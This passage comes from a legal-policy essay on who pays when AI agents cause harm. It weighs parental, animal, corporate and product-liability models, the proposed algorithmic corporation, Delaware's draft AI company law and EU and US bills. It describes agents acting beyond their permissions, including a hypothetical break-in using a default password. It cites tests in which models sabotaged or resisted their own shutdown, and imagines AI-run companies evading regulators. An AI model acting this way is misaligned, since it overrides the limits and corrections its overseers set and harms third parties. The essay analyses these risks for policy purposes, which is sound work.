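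A good record at one stage may show little about the next. An agent that could only read a meter never had the chance to try a default password, so relying on its clean record would not have protected the florist. Tests for promotion would have to give the agent the wider access in a sealed copy of the building's systems, and each new version of the model would need to qualify again. Approving a faulty model could also release thousands of copies with the same fault on the same day, whereas an examiner who passes a bad driver puts only one dangerous person on the road. It would be safer to limit the number of copies at first, as well as what each can do.

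Promotion for good behaviour also gives a developer a reason to hide bad behaviour. A developer that expected to lose permissions after every reported break-in would report fewer break-ins. The penalty for concealing an incident would therefore have to be much worse than the penalty for having one. A developer that reported a fault and fixed it should also be able to qualify again quickly.

### Should a company get a parent's leniency?

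American courts have good reasons for being lenient with parents. The North Carolina Supreme Court refused to hold a father liable for a rape that his 17-year-old son committed late at night. The parents had sought professional help for the boy early and often, and the judges thought that little more was possible short of guarding him 24 hours a day. This reasoning applies less well to a developer that runs an agent on its own computers, because the developer can monitor the agent around the clock and shut it down.

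Section 316 limits a parent's duty to the control that the parent actually has. A court that applied this principle consistently would demand much more of a developer than of Brian Hall's parents, because the developer has more control. The exception would be a model that the developer had published for anyone to download, but the court could still ask whether the decision to publish was careful. Parents also do not choose their child's temperament or sell copies of the child for profit, and they have to live with an immature child for years, while a developer can hold an AI agent back until it is ready.

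The $10 million example shows how leniency would affect a developer's incentives. Testing costs $50,000 and cuts the expected harm from $200,000 to $100,000. Suppose nobody has yet seen the agent misbehave, and a court would regard testing and fixing the fault as proper supervision.

| Rule for parents | Developer's expected cost without testing | With testing |
|---|---|---|
| Section 316, if the court looks only for known misbehaviour | $0 | $50,000 |
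| Germany, if the court expects a developer to test | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| France | $200,000 | $150,000 |

Under the American rule, the developer does not test, because, as with the keeper of an ordinary animal, discovering a danger would increase its liability. The increase is smaller than the keeper's, since careful parents are not liable for the accidents that still happen. The American rule also does not prevent the deployment worth only $100,000. The German rule makes the developer test but, like negligence, still allows that deployment, which only the French rule prevents.

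Section 316 can apply to a developer only if a court is willing to call the developer a parent, and it does not reward research that the court never hears about. Under German law, a developer benefits from any care it can document. This is an advantage over ordinary negligence, because the developer already has the test reports and logs that a victim would otherwise have to demand. But only the French rule rewards research that is too new for a judge to recognise.

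None of the three rules ensures that there is money to pay the victim. Insurance partly solves this problem for families. Judge Cook thought that few victims in Illinois had needed to sue a young driver's parents because the household's car insurance normally covers the child. A child may also grow up to earn enough to pay a judgment, but an AI agent will not.

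## What if an AI agent were treated as a company?

A legislature could give an AI agent money of its own by treating it as a company, and the florist would then have a defendant with assets. A company is also a legal person that can owe its neighbours a duty of care, so the florist would not need the fiction that a machine can commit a wrong for which its employer must pay. But somebody would have to choose how much money the company holds, and that choice would largely determine the effect on safety.

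### What the owners stand to lose

A company owns property and makes contracts in its own name, and it is liable for its own wrongs. Scherer explains that in the Middle Ages a company was generally an extension of its owners. They had to pay its debts, so they invested only in businesses they could control closely. Separate legal personality and limited liability made it easier to raise money for large projects.

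The legal person would be a registered entity, not the software itself. The entity would own the money, and the AI agent would run it. Alexander and colleagues make a similar point about rivers to which some countries have given legal personality. They say the person is an organisation with rights and duties concerning the river, rather than the river itself.

Suppose the bakery puts $15,000 into such a company and lets the agent manage the site's electricity through it. The florist, who has lost $60,000, can recover only the $15,000, because the bakery owes nothing more as owner. A supplier could have asked the bakery for a guarantee or insisted on payment in advance. The florist had no chance to do either, so limited liability is harder to justify when the company injures a stranger than when it fails to pay a supplier or lender.

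Limited liability does not protect owners from claims over their own conduct. Someone who owns a taxi company and carelessly drives one of its taxis is liable as the driver. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent company is directly liable for pollution from a subsidiary's plant if the parent itself ran the plant. A developer that trained an agent carelessly would still be liable in negligence, so the florist could sue the developer as well as the company.

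Scherer had in mind a rule that would limit the liability of designers and manufacturers as well as owners. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that if a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell victims to claim their damages from the car, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing.

### When courts reach the owners

Courts sometimes make a company's owners pay what it owes, which American lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. They may do so when owners mix the company's money with their own, use the company for fraud or leave it with far too little money. But courts are reluctant. In the 1926 streetcar case in which Cardozo warned about metaphors, the parent company did not have to pay even though it owned almost all of its subsidiary's shares.

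*Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) is the standard example of how owners can exploit this protection. A New York taxi ran down John Walkovszky and severely injured him. The taxi belonged to a company that owned only two taxis and carried the minimum insurance the law then required, $10,000 per taxi. Walkovszky alleged that Carlton, the company's shareholder, had ten such companies and ran them as one business, with shared finances, supplies, repairs, employees and garages.

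New York's highest court held that this was not enough to make Carlton pay personally. The majority reasoned that the law lets people form companies to avoid personal liability. Walkovszky would have had to show that Carlton was really doing business on his own account, for example by moving his personal money in and out of the companies. If the compulsory insurance was too low, the majority said, the legislature should raise it. Judge Keating dissented, arguing that the owners had deliberately underfunded the companies and drained their income to avoid paying for accidents that a large taxi fleet was bound to cause. Walkovszky later rewrote his complaint, and the courts let the case go ahead.

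Splitting up a business this way would be much cheaper with AI agents. Each of Carlton's companies needed at least a car and a driver, while a company for an AI agent needs little more than a registration and a bank account. A developer with 1,000 deployments could put each in a separate company.

### The Roman slave's fund

Roman law had an older version of the same device. A slave was property and could own nothing, but a master could let the slave manage a fund, the *peculium*, and trade with it. People who dealt with the slave could sue the master, but normally only up to the value of the fund. A master who had ordered the deal, or had put the slave in charge of a business, lost this limit and had to pay in full.

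The limit applied to the slave's business debts. If a slave damaged somebody's property, the master had to pay for the damage or hand the slave over to the victim. A master who knew what the slave was doing and could have stopped it had to pay in full. Handing over an AI agent would do nothing for the florist, who could simply subscribe to another copy. The exception for masters who knew is more useful, because a modern legislature could deny limited liability to an owner that knew its agent behaved dangerously and did not correct it. However, this might discourage owners from checking how their agents behave.

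### A company with $3 million

Limited liability can make a company judgment-proof by design. Suppose, again, that there is a risk of a $10 million accident, but the company that would have to pay for it has only $3 million. Without testing, the company faces a 2% chance of losing $3 million, an expected liability of $60,000. Testing halves that to $30,000 but costs $50,000, bringing the total to $80,000. The company therefore does not test, although testing would save society a net $50,000.

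The company also deploys the agent too readily. A deployment worth $100,000 looks profitable to a company that expects to pay $60,000, even though the full cost to society without testing is $200,000.

Legislatures have three obvious repairs. They can require a minimum amount of capital, require insurance or make the owners pay whatever the company cannot.

| Rule | Expected cost without testing | With testing | Does the company test? |
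|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million and limited liability | $60,000 | $80,000 | No |
| Minimum capital of $6 million | $120,000 | $110,000 | Yes |
| Full insurance, and the insurer can check for testing | $200,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
| Full insurance, and the insurer cannot check | $200,000 | $250,000 | No |
| Owners pay the rest, and can afford to | $200,000 | $150,000 | Yes |

Testing lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point, so it is worth $50,000 to the company only if the company has more than $5 million to lose. A capital requirement above that level would lead the company to take the right precautions even though it would not cover the whole loss. But the money would have to stay in the company, mostly idle. A legislature would also have to set the figure without knowing how much testing costs or how much harm each kind of agent could do.

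Insurance does more for victims, because it covers the full $10 million. But an insurer that cannot tell which companies test will charge them all $200,000, so testing only adds $50,000 to a company's costs. The premium still stops the deployment worth $100,000. Compulsory insurance is therefore more reliable at preventing bad deployments than at making companies take more care with the rest. The minimum cover also has to keep up with the harm, and New York's minimum of $10,000 per taxi did not.

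Owners' liability works well if the owners are rich and courts enforce it every time. Veil piercing is much less certain. If courts made the owners pay the other $7 million in a quarter of accidents, the average payment would be $4.75 million, and testing would still not be worthwhile. To make it worthwhile, courts would have to reach the owners in at least 29% of accidents, which would be a large change from the court's approach in *Walkovszky*.

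### Could software run a company already?

In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a widget manufacturer called Personless Corporation. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) recounts how the company bought back all its shares, dismissed its employees and left computers to manage it. It could still enforce its contracts and had to perform them, so losing every human made little difference to its legal status.

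Bayern (2017) argues in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* that American law already allows something similar. Corporations generally need human directors, but a limited liability company, or LLC, can adopt almost any form of management. A founder could set up an LLC as its only member, or owner, with an operating agreement that commits the LLC to act as a piece of software directs. The founder would then transfer the software to the LLC and withdraw, leaving the agreement in force. The software would control the LLC, which is a legal person, though the software itself would still not be one.

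Under a model statute for LLCs, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. To avoid this, Bayern suggests setting up two LLCs and making each a member of the other. When the founder leaves both, each still has one member. Only one state would need to allow this, since courts elsewhere generally judge a company's internal affairs by the law of the state where it was formed.

Scherer disputed this reading in his 2018 article, arguing that courts were unlikely to accept an arrangement that legislatures never meant to allow. His prediction seems fair for two LLCs that own each other and have no humans behind them. But Bayern points out that a human member with no real power would serve just as well. Scherer's objection matters less if someone is willing to take that role, because courts would then not have to accept a company with no human owner.

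### Organisations run partly by code

American courts have already dealt with businesses whose founders hoped software would replace the company. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), code on a blockchain carries out routine work, and holders of the organisation's digital tokens vote on changes. Blycha and colleagues call DAOs the closest exception to the rule that no autonomous system is a legal person, but add that legally recognised DAOs still need human input and registration.

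In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, sued a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) that ran an unregistered trading platform. The founders had transferred control of the platform from their LLC to token holders in 2021, telling them this would protect it from regulators. The agency served its lawsuit through the website's help chat and an online forum. A federal judge in California held that the DAO was an unincorporated association that the agency could sue. Nobody appeared in court to defend it, and in June 2023 the court ordered it to pay about $643,000 and shut down.

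The agency had gone further in a settlement with the founders, claiming that anyone who voted with their tokens was personally liable for the association's debts. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, partly because this would discourage people from helping to run a DAO.

Andrew Samuels lost money on tokens from Lido, a service that pools customers' cryptocurrency to earn rewards. He sued, claiming that the sale of the tokens had broken securities law. In November 2024, in *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, another federal judge in California, Vince Chhabria, held that Lido could plausibly be a general partnership. People who run a business together for profit form a general partnership even if they don't intend to, and each partner is personally liable for its debts. Chhabria let the claim proceed against three investment firms that had allegedly taken part in governing Lido, but dismissed it against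 a fourth because Samuels had not alleged that the firm took part. The ruling did not decide whether any of them owed Samuels money.

People who let software run a business without registering a company therefore risk unlimited liability. That gives them a strong reason to register one. Their reason to supervise the software is weaker, because in both cases the people most at risk were those who took part. These rules also depend on human participants, since a program that ran a business alone would have no partners for a victim to sue.

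### Which agent did it?

A victim also has to identify the agent that caused the harm. *How to Count AIs*, by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, illustrates this with a story set in 2030. A man lets an AI agent improve his slow internet connection. It makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because his home has been using a defence contractor's network, which some agent had accessed by entering default credentials. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

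The article separates two problems of identity. "Thin" identity means connecting an agent's act to a responsible human. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that there may be no such human, because an agent can outlive the person it worked for or become detached from them. "Thick" identity means working out which pieces of software form one agent with stable goals, so that a penalty affects whatever made the decision.

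An example with identical twins shows why thick identity matters. If Betty misbehaves and the law always punishes Anna, Betty has no reason to stop unless she cares about Anna. If the twins do not mind which of them gets her way, punishing only one will not deter either. The law has to know whether it is dealing with one set of goals or two, and for AI agents this is an open question. In tests that the article cites, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and several models resisted shutdown more when they read that the computer held their only copy.

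### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, to solve both problems. It would work as follows.

1. Humans register the company and disclose that they own it. A change of owner takes effect only when they record it publicly.
2. The company has its own identification number. It can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.
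3. An AI manager receives a private cryptographic key. An act signed with this key counts as the company's act.
4. The manager gives other agents digital permissions that are as narrow as it likes. One agent might inspect network settings without changing them, while another might spend up to $100.
5. Banks and suppliers check each signature and its limits against a public registry, in much the same way as a browser checks that a website is genuine.
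6. If the company does harm, the victim sues it. The owners can lose what they put in, and courts can still pierce the veil.

The company could not argue in its defence that a junior agent had exceeded its authority, because the agent would not be legally separate from the company. This would remove the dispute over "frolics" that complicates the employee model. A supplier could also check the registry to find out whether the bakery's agent may order $9,000 worth of flour.

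The proposal works less well for the florist. A signature is useful when somebody asks to see it, but the agent that turned off the cooling only had to enter a factory-default password. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the market for verified agents cannot protect strangers, and they propose eventually requiring agents that act in public to work through A-corps. Even with that requirement, an agent would have no reason to sign a break-in, so a statute would need to attribute to the company everything done by agents running on computers it pays for, signed or not.

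### Would an AI with something to lose obey the law?

An AI agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. If it can hold them only through an A-corp, damages against the company leave it with less to spend on its goals. Arbel and colleagues conclude that a capable agent will therefore take precautions against liability, even if it does not care about the law for its own sake.

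They expect the same pressure to settle which software belongs to which agent. Suppose one copy of a model is booking a flight to Istanbul and another wants to book one to Copenhagen. If the first holds the company's key, it will give the second only narrow permissions until it has reason to trust it. If an AI manager trusts the wrong agents, they will spend the company's money on other things and the company will fail. The surviving companies should behave like single agents with fairly stable goals, and outsiders don't have to find out what those goals are.

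This is an ingenious way around a hard problem, but it depends on conditions that may not hold. An AI manager can lose only what the company has, so with $3 million at stake, it would make the same calculation as a human manager and skip the testing. It also has little to lose near the end of a task, when it no longer needs the money. Learning through failure takes time, and meanwhile strangers bear much of the damage that the failing companies do.

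The money also belongs to the human owners, who may want to take it out. The article concedes in a footnote that an owner might withdraw everything and close the company. It suggests that owners of successful companies would instead let their AIs spend some of the money on the AIs' own goals, as a kind of salary. But an owner who fears a large claim has good reason to withdraw the money, as Keating thought the taxi owners had done.

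Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation, in which language models face changing legal penalties, as evidence that models respond to incentives. The simulation supports the claim that models can weigh a penalty they are told about. It is weaker evidence about how an agent would behave when it has to notice a legal risk for itself in the middle of a long task.

### Objections from people who fear AI-run companies

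Some critics object to saying that AI agents want anything. Arbel and colleagues reply that they are describing only behaviour. An agent that keeps acting to bring about a result will change course when one route becomes more expensive, whether or not it feels anything. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) argue in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* that machines are not the kind of thing that can have rights. That objection has less force here, because the rights would belong to a company with human owners.

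A more serious worry is that an AI might behave well only until it is powerful enough not to, and that an A-corp would help it gather the resources. Arbel and colleagues answer that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that courts can trace and confiscate those held in a registered company. An AI that is doing well under the law also has more to lose by breaking it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from a similar fear, that AIs with goals humans do not share will come into a conflict with them that could turn violent. Arbel and colleagues' answer is plausible for an AI that needs the legal system to keep its wealth, but it fails for one that expects to escape the system's reach, which is the case that worries the critics most.

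*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) rejects the whole approach. It argues that almost any right for AI leads towards more rights and eventually leaves humans with too little power. Companies are its main example of how this could happen quickly. Hoel's summary, *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026), points out that companies have gained many of the rights of persons over several centuries, including the right to spend money on influencing elections. An AI that runs a company could use all of these rights. Delaware is considering a draft law that would let AI agents manage companies (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*).

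*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes the scenario that Hoel and Aguirre fear. Thousands of AI-run companies register in the Marshall Islands and do business in America or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group files lawsuits, moves its assets to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them. A human-run competitor has to consider both fines and prison, but these companies have no human manager who could go to prison, so they would break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeded the expected fine.

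Arbel and colleagues expect AIs to form few companies, because registering and funding each one costs money and splitting up makes a business harder to run. They point out that AT&T has not divided itself into millions of subsidiaries. Carlton's taxis are a better comparison, because a large, solvent company gains little from splitting, while a business that expects to injure people can gain a great deal. Companies might also move abroad, a threat that the law professor Lynn LoPucki has raised too in arguing for a ban on businesses run by algorithms. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments can control access to their markets and to computing power. Such controls would more easily stop companies that need American customers than companies that intend to defraud them.

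The argument about prison also has limits, because no manager would go to prison for most accidents like the florist's. It matters for fraud and deliberate hacking, but even then, a human who directs an A-corp to commit a crime would remain liable for it.

Arbel and colleagues rely on voters to check the political power of A-corps. Voters could tax A-corps, share out the proceeds and keep AI out of critical sectors. Hoel's point about election spending is a good reply, since wealthy A-corps could try to influence those votes. A legislature might try to grant A-corps only some of a company's usual rights. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can take apart in this way. In the United States, the right to spend on elections may be difficult to withhold, because the Supreme Court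 has held that the Constitution protects companies' political speech.

Both camps want a public registry that connects every agent to a human, but they disagree about what that human must do. For Arbel and colleagues, it is enough to own the company. Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human who has real control over it and is responsible for what it does. They admit that they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to play that role. The A-corp has the same problem, since its registered owner might be somebody with no other assets.

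### Incentives on the AI and on its developer

An A-corp puts financial pressure on the AI that runs it, but only a developer can change how the next version behaves. The company model therefore only partly meets the first of the five tests, whether a rule reaches whoever can make the agent safer. For example, an AI manager could deny a junior agent access to the building controls but could not retrain the underlying model.

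Owners should pay more for a model that does not lose their money, which gives the developer some incentive to make its model safer. Limited liability weakens that incentive. In the earlier example, 1,000 small businesses each have a 1% chance per year of causing a $60,000 loss. If each runs its agent through a company with only $15,000, it expects to lose $150 a year, so together they would pay at most $150,000 more for a safer agent. Removing the habit would cost the developer $200,000, so it would not remove it even if every customer knew about the problem.

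The model also leaves open whether the company would be strictly liable for harm or liable only for negligence. An AI manager whose company had enough to lose would gain from checks on its junior agents that no court could see, but only under strict liability. It would also gain from finding their dangerous habits early. The developer has no comparable reason to do unseen safety research or look for dangers, unless it owns the company or is liable for its own part in the harm. If it owns the company, a record that it knew of the danger and still gave the company little money could help a victim pierce the corporate veil and make the developer pay.

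Limited liability is worst at discouraging deployments that do more harm than good and at ensuring that someone can pay for the harm. Insurance can correct both faults if the minimum cover reflects the harm an agent could do. To improve the agent itself, a legislature would also have to keep the developer liable in its own right, preferably without proof of carelessness. The florist could then collect $15,000 from the bakery's company and the other $45,000 from the developer or the company's insurer, and could use the registry to help show whose agent had turned off the cooling.

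## What have legislatures chosen?

No legislature has made an AI system a legal person. Several American states have ruled out AI personhood, while Delaware is considering a law for companies that AI agents would manage. Most other laws and bills treat AI as a product or stop businesses from blaming it. Very few borrow from the laws on animals or children.

### Electronic persons in Europe

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution on robots by 396 votes to 123. It asked the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, to consider several ways of paying for the harm robots do, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and limited liability for manufacturers and owners who paid into such a fund. The last option was to give the most sophisticated robots, in the long run, "the status of electronic persons responsible for making good any damage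 they may cause".

That phrase drew most of the attention, but the same resolution stated that, for the time being, a human had to be responsible. It also proposed that the longer a robot's training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. This proposal is closer to Scherer's interest in upbringing than to anything in company law.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter against electronic personality. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that a robot could not have a human's legal status without acquiring human rights, and that the company was the wrong model because a company always has humans behind it. This objection to the company model is much weaker against a registered company with a human owner and an AI manager than against a robot that is itself a legal person.

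In November 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission advised that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, because existing people and companies could and should be held responsible for the harm these systems cause. An electronic person would need its own money to pay damages, which would in effect cap liability. Victims would then try to seek compensation from whoever was behind it, as they do with companies.

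The group preferred a version of the employee model for some uses. A business that used an autonomous system in place of a human assistant would be liable for the system as it would have been for the assistant. Courts would judge the system by the human standard at first, and by comparable systems on the market once those outperformed humans. This addresses the complaint that a human standard becomes too low as AI improves. For technology that exposes the public to serious danger, the group recommended strict liability for whoever had more control over the risk. That could be the developer, if it kept changing the system and provided the services the system ran on.

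The Parliament dropped electronic personality in October 2020. It instead proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and caps of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property. Operators could not have avoided liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. The Commission did not adopt this plan either.

### American laws against personhood

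Idaho passed a law in 2022 that prohibits granting personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, land, bodies of water, plants, weather or astronomical objects. The lists suggest that legislators were mainly worried about campaigns for the rights of rivers, lakes and animals, and added AI as a precaution.

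Both laws are in force. Neither would change the florist's claim, because the florist could not have sued the agent anyway. They probably would not stop an AI from managing a company, since the company, not the AI, would be the legal person.

Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, goes further. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" and bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as a company's director or manager. The owner or user would be responsible for harm the system caused, and the developer would be liable only for a defect or its own negligence. The florist would gain a clear claim against the bakery, which cannot retrain the agent. The bill lapses unless the legislature passes it by the end of the session on 31 December 2026.

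In September 2026, Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel announced a similar proposal. It would confirm that AI is not a person and that people cannot use it to avoid criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026). Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, says it targets people who use AI to commit crimes. Criminal law already covers people who commit crimes with a tool. A case like the florist's is harder, because the agent broke in without anyone intending it to. Kentucky's next regular session begins in January 2027.

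### Delaware's AI company

Delaware's company law matters far beyond the state. Quinn reports that nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. A June draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, with an AI agent as its manager. Nobody had introduced the draft in the legislature by 19 November, and probably nobody will before 2027.

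Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, describes the plan as giving an AI agent its own legal entity, but the draft is more conventional, because the company would be the legal person and its one owner would form it and choose the agent. During an initial trial period, only a Delaware company or other organisation could own an AIC, and it would have to name a human representative. One AIC could not own another, which would rule out the arrangement Bayern suggested for LLCs, in which two AI-run companies own each other. An AIC that lost its owner would have to close.

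A committee under Delaware's Secretary of State would choose applicants for the trial and could exempt them from particular state rules. Each test could last up to 24 months. Applicants would have to report harmful incidents promptly and be able to shut their agents down. The law would expire after three years unless the legislature extended it.

Under the liability terms, the company alone would owe its debts. If it was "adequately capitalized", its owner would not be liable merely because the company was the owner's "instrumentality", or under agency law. This would take away two arguments that a victim might use against a deployer, namely that the agent was the deployer's tool and that it was the deployer's representative. The owner would remain liable in three situations:

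- It used the company for fraud, or broke a law in a way it should have recognised as illegal.
- It let the company do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose.
- Its own conduct made it liable under some other law, such as negligence.

How well this protects victims depends on how much money the company must hold. It would need enough capital for its line of business, and cash at least equal to a minimum that the Secretary of State would set. The draft contains no figure or formula. In the earlier example of a $10 million accident, a company had reason to test its agent only if it stood to lose more than $5 million, so a low minimum would leave it with little reason to take care.

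Another clause could help victims much more, because it requires the owner to add money whenever the company is no longer adequately capitalised and lets the company's creditors enforce that duty. Suppose the minimum is $15,000, the bakery's company holds about that much, and a court orders it to pay the florist $60,000. The company now needs assets of more than $75,000 to be adequately capitalised, so the bakery would have to put in another $60,000. The florist could then collect the full amount, and limited liability would not have reduced the bakery's loss.

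But the draft also provides that the owner is not liable for the company's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to decide which clause prevails. A bakery that closed its company straight after the accident might argue that the duty to add money had ended. The legislature would do better to settle this question in the text, because the answer determines whether the AIC is a limited liability company.

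Under the draft, a court would presume that the company knew any fact that its agent held or could derive from its training, and that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its acts. Ayres and Balkin suggested the presumption about intention. The presumption about knowledge goes as far as Mik feared, because it covers whatever the model learned in training unless the company proves otherwise. Neither presumption applies to the owner.

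Strangers get less protection than customers. Anyone who deals with an AIC during the trial must first be told who owns it and that the arrangement is temporary. The committee must check that these people are safe if a test fails. Applicants must describe the risks to everyone else, but the committee has no matching duty to check that those people are safe. Insurance would be optional.

Quinn emphasizes that the public could not obtain most of the records that regulators collected. Similar secrecy for AI agents might make owners more willing to report what their agents did wrong, but it would also keep a business from learning that another copy of its agent had broken into someone else's system.

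The Delaware General Assembly's draft has no special rule for developers. A developer that formed an AIC would have its own money at stake and could retrain the agent. If the bakery formed the AIC, the florist would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product law to sue the developer. The plan already has opponents in Washington. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that House Oversight Committee chair James Comer wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to request documents about it.

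### AI as a product

The largest change to product law is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer stays liable for faults introduced by its later updates and for failing to supply an update needed for safety. This suits AI agents because developers keep changing them after the sale.

The florist could not claim under the Directive, though, because it compensates only individuals and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, such as flowers for sale. If the agent had instead turned off the heating in a flat, and a frozen pipe had burst and ruined the tenant's furniture, the tenant could have claimed.

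The Directive also lets a manufacturer avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence. A developer cannot rely on its own failure to look, because the test is what anyone could have discovered. But the defence becomes easier for all developers to prove if nobody investigates a type of flaw, much as shared ignorance protected the horse's keeper in *Ford*.

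The EU dropped a proposed law that might have helped the florist more. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have covered claims by businesses and individuals based on carelessness. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's breach of duty had caused what its AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. A business in the florist's position therefore depends on national law, which may be quite generous in Germany or France but may not be elsewhere.

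In the United States, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in late September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims over them, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. That would settle nationwide the question that Judge Conway answered only provisionally in *Garcia*.

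The bill is not always as strict as the label suggests. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which opposes the bill, quotes it as making developers liable for a "failure to exercise reasonable care" that causes harm, which is a negligence standard. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it has passed by then.

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 is stricter. Its central duty is to ensure that use of a chatbot "does not cause injury to a user" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). The bill covers a chatbot's developer and businesses that offer it to the public, and a provider could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care. The duty appears to go beyond ordinary product law, which does not make a knife manufacturer pay merely because a sharp knife cut someone.

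The wording also limits the duty to users, so it doesn't protect people like the florist, who never used the bakery's agent. Three consumer and privacy groups wrote the model bill behind A5607 with chatbots in mind, and its motto, as Giella describes it, is that chatbots are products and not people. Much of the damage agents do is to people who don't use them, so a legislature that copied the New Jersey wording for agents would leave many of the victims who most need a claim without one.

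The bill passed its first committee on 19 October 2026 by five votes to one, with one abstention, and was still before the Assembly Appropriations Committee in mid-November. A rival New Jersey bill, A5090, would fine companies $20,000 per violation for failing to prevent certain harms, but would excuse those that made reasonable efforts.

### A human standard for the agent

Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358 of 2025 came closest to treating an AI agent as an employee, with the developer as its employer. It would have made developers of certain advanced models strictly liable to non-users harmed by model conduct that would count as negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime if a human had done it. The bill would not have applied if the user had intended the harm or could reasonably have foreseen it.

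"Strict liability" is therefore narrower here than it is for the owner of a tiger. The victim must show that the model behaved worse than a careful human would have, but need not prove that the developer was careless. As under Huberman's theory, the developer would owe nothing for an accident that no careful human could have avoided.

Under the bill, which Rhode Island's legislature did not pass, the florist would have had a strong claim against the developer for the full $60,000, because the break-in would be a wrong if a human had done it and the office manager had no reason to expect it. Like the employee model, the bill rewards research that courts never see but handles blameless accidents poorly.

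### Barring the excuse

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is much simpler. When a victim sues someone who developed, modified or used an AI system, the defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Utah passed a narrower rule in 2024. A business that breaks certain consumer-protection laws there cannot argue in its defense that generative AI made the statement or did the act.

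AB 316 removes one defence but creates no new duty. The florist would still have to prove negligence or a defect. The developer could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in, that its agent was not the cause, or that somebody else was partly to blame. A lawyer may be able to present much of the removed defence as a claim about foreseeability.

AB 316's effect on safety depends on how often the excuse would otherwise have worked. In the $10 million example, a developer that skips testing expects to pay $200,000 in damages, while $50,000 of testing would satisfy the court. If the excuse succeeded half the time, the expected damages would still be $100,000, so the developer would test. Skipping the tests would save money only if the excuse succeeded in more than three cases out of four. The court in Hamm rejected a similar argument without a statute. AB 316 is therefore best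 seen as a way to prevent a bad precedent.

Two proposals in Congress would do more to create new claims. One is a bill that Hawley and the Democratic Senator Chris Murphy introduced after the summer's security incidents. It would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*), which would address the gap Ohm described in the existing hacking statute. The florist's loss began with an unauthorised login, so the bill might well cover it.

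The other proposal is the CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in draft in October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The florist is one such third party, and few of the product bills were written with such people in mind.

### Animals and learner drivers

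Legislators have shown little interest in the animal model. The Idaho and Utah laws list AI and animals together, but only among things that cannot be persons.

The best-known exception is a Russian draft law from 2016, which was never enacted. Dmitry Grishin, an internet entrepreneur who invests in robotics, commissioned it from the law firm Dentons. The draft compared ordinary robots with animals, since both are property that can act on its own. For robots that took part in business, it used the company as a model. An owner could register such a "robot-agent" and give it property, and the robot-agent would answer for its obligations with that property.

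No legislature appears to have considered treating an AI agent as a minor, but rules for self-driving cars resemble those for learner drivers. California issues separate permits for testing with a human driver, testing without one, and offering cars to the public. A company that tests must also show that it can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. The permits belong to the company, so the state did not have to decide the car's legal status.

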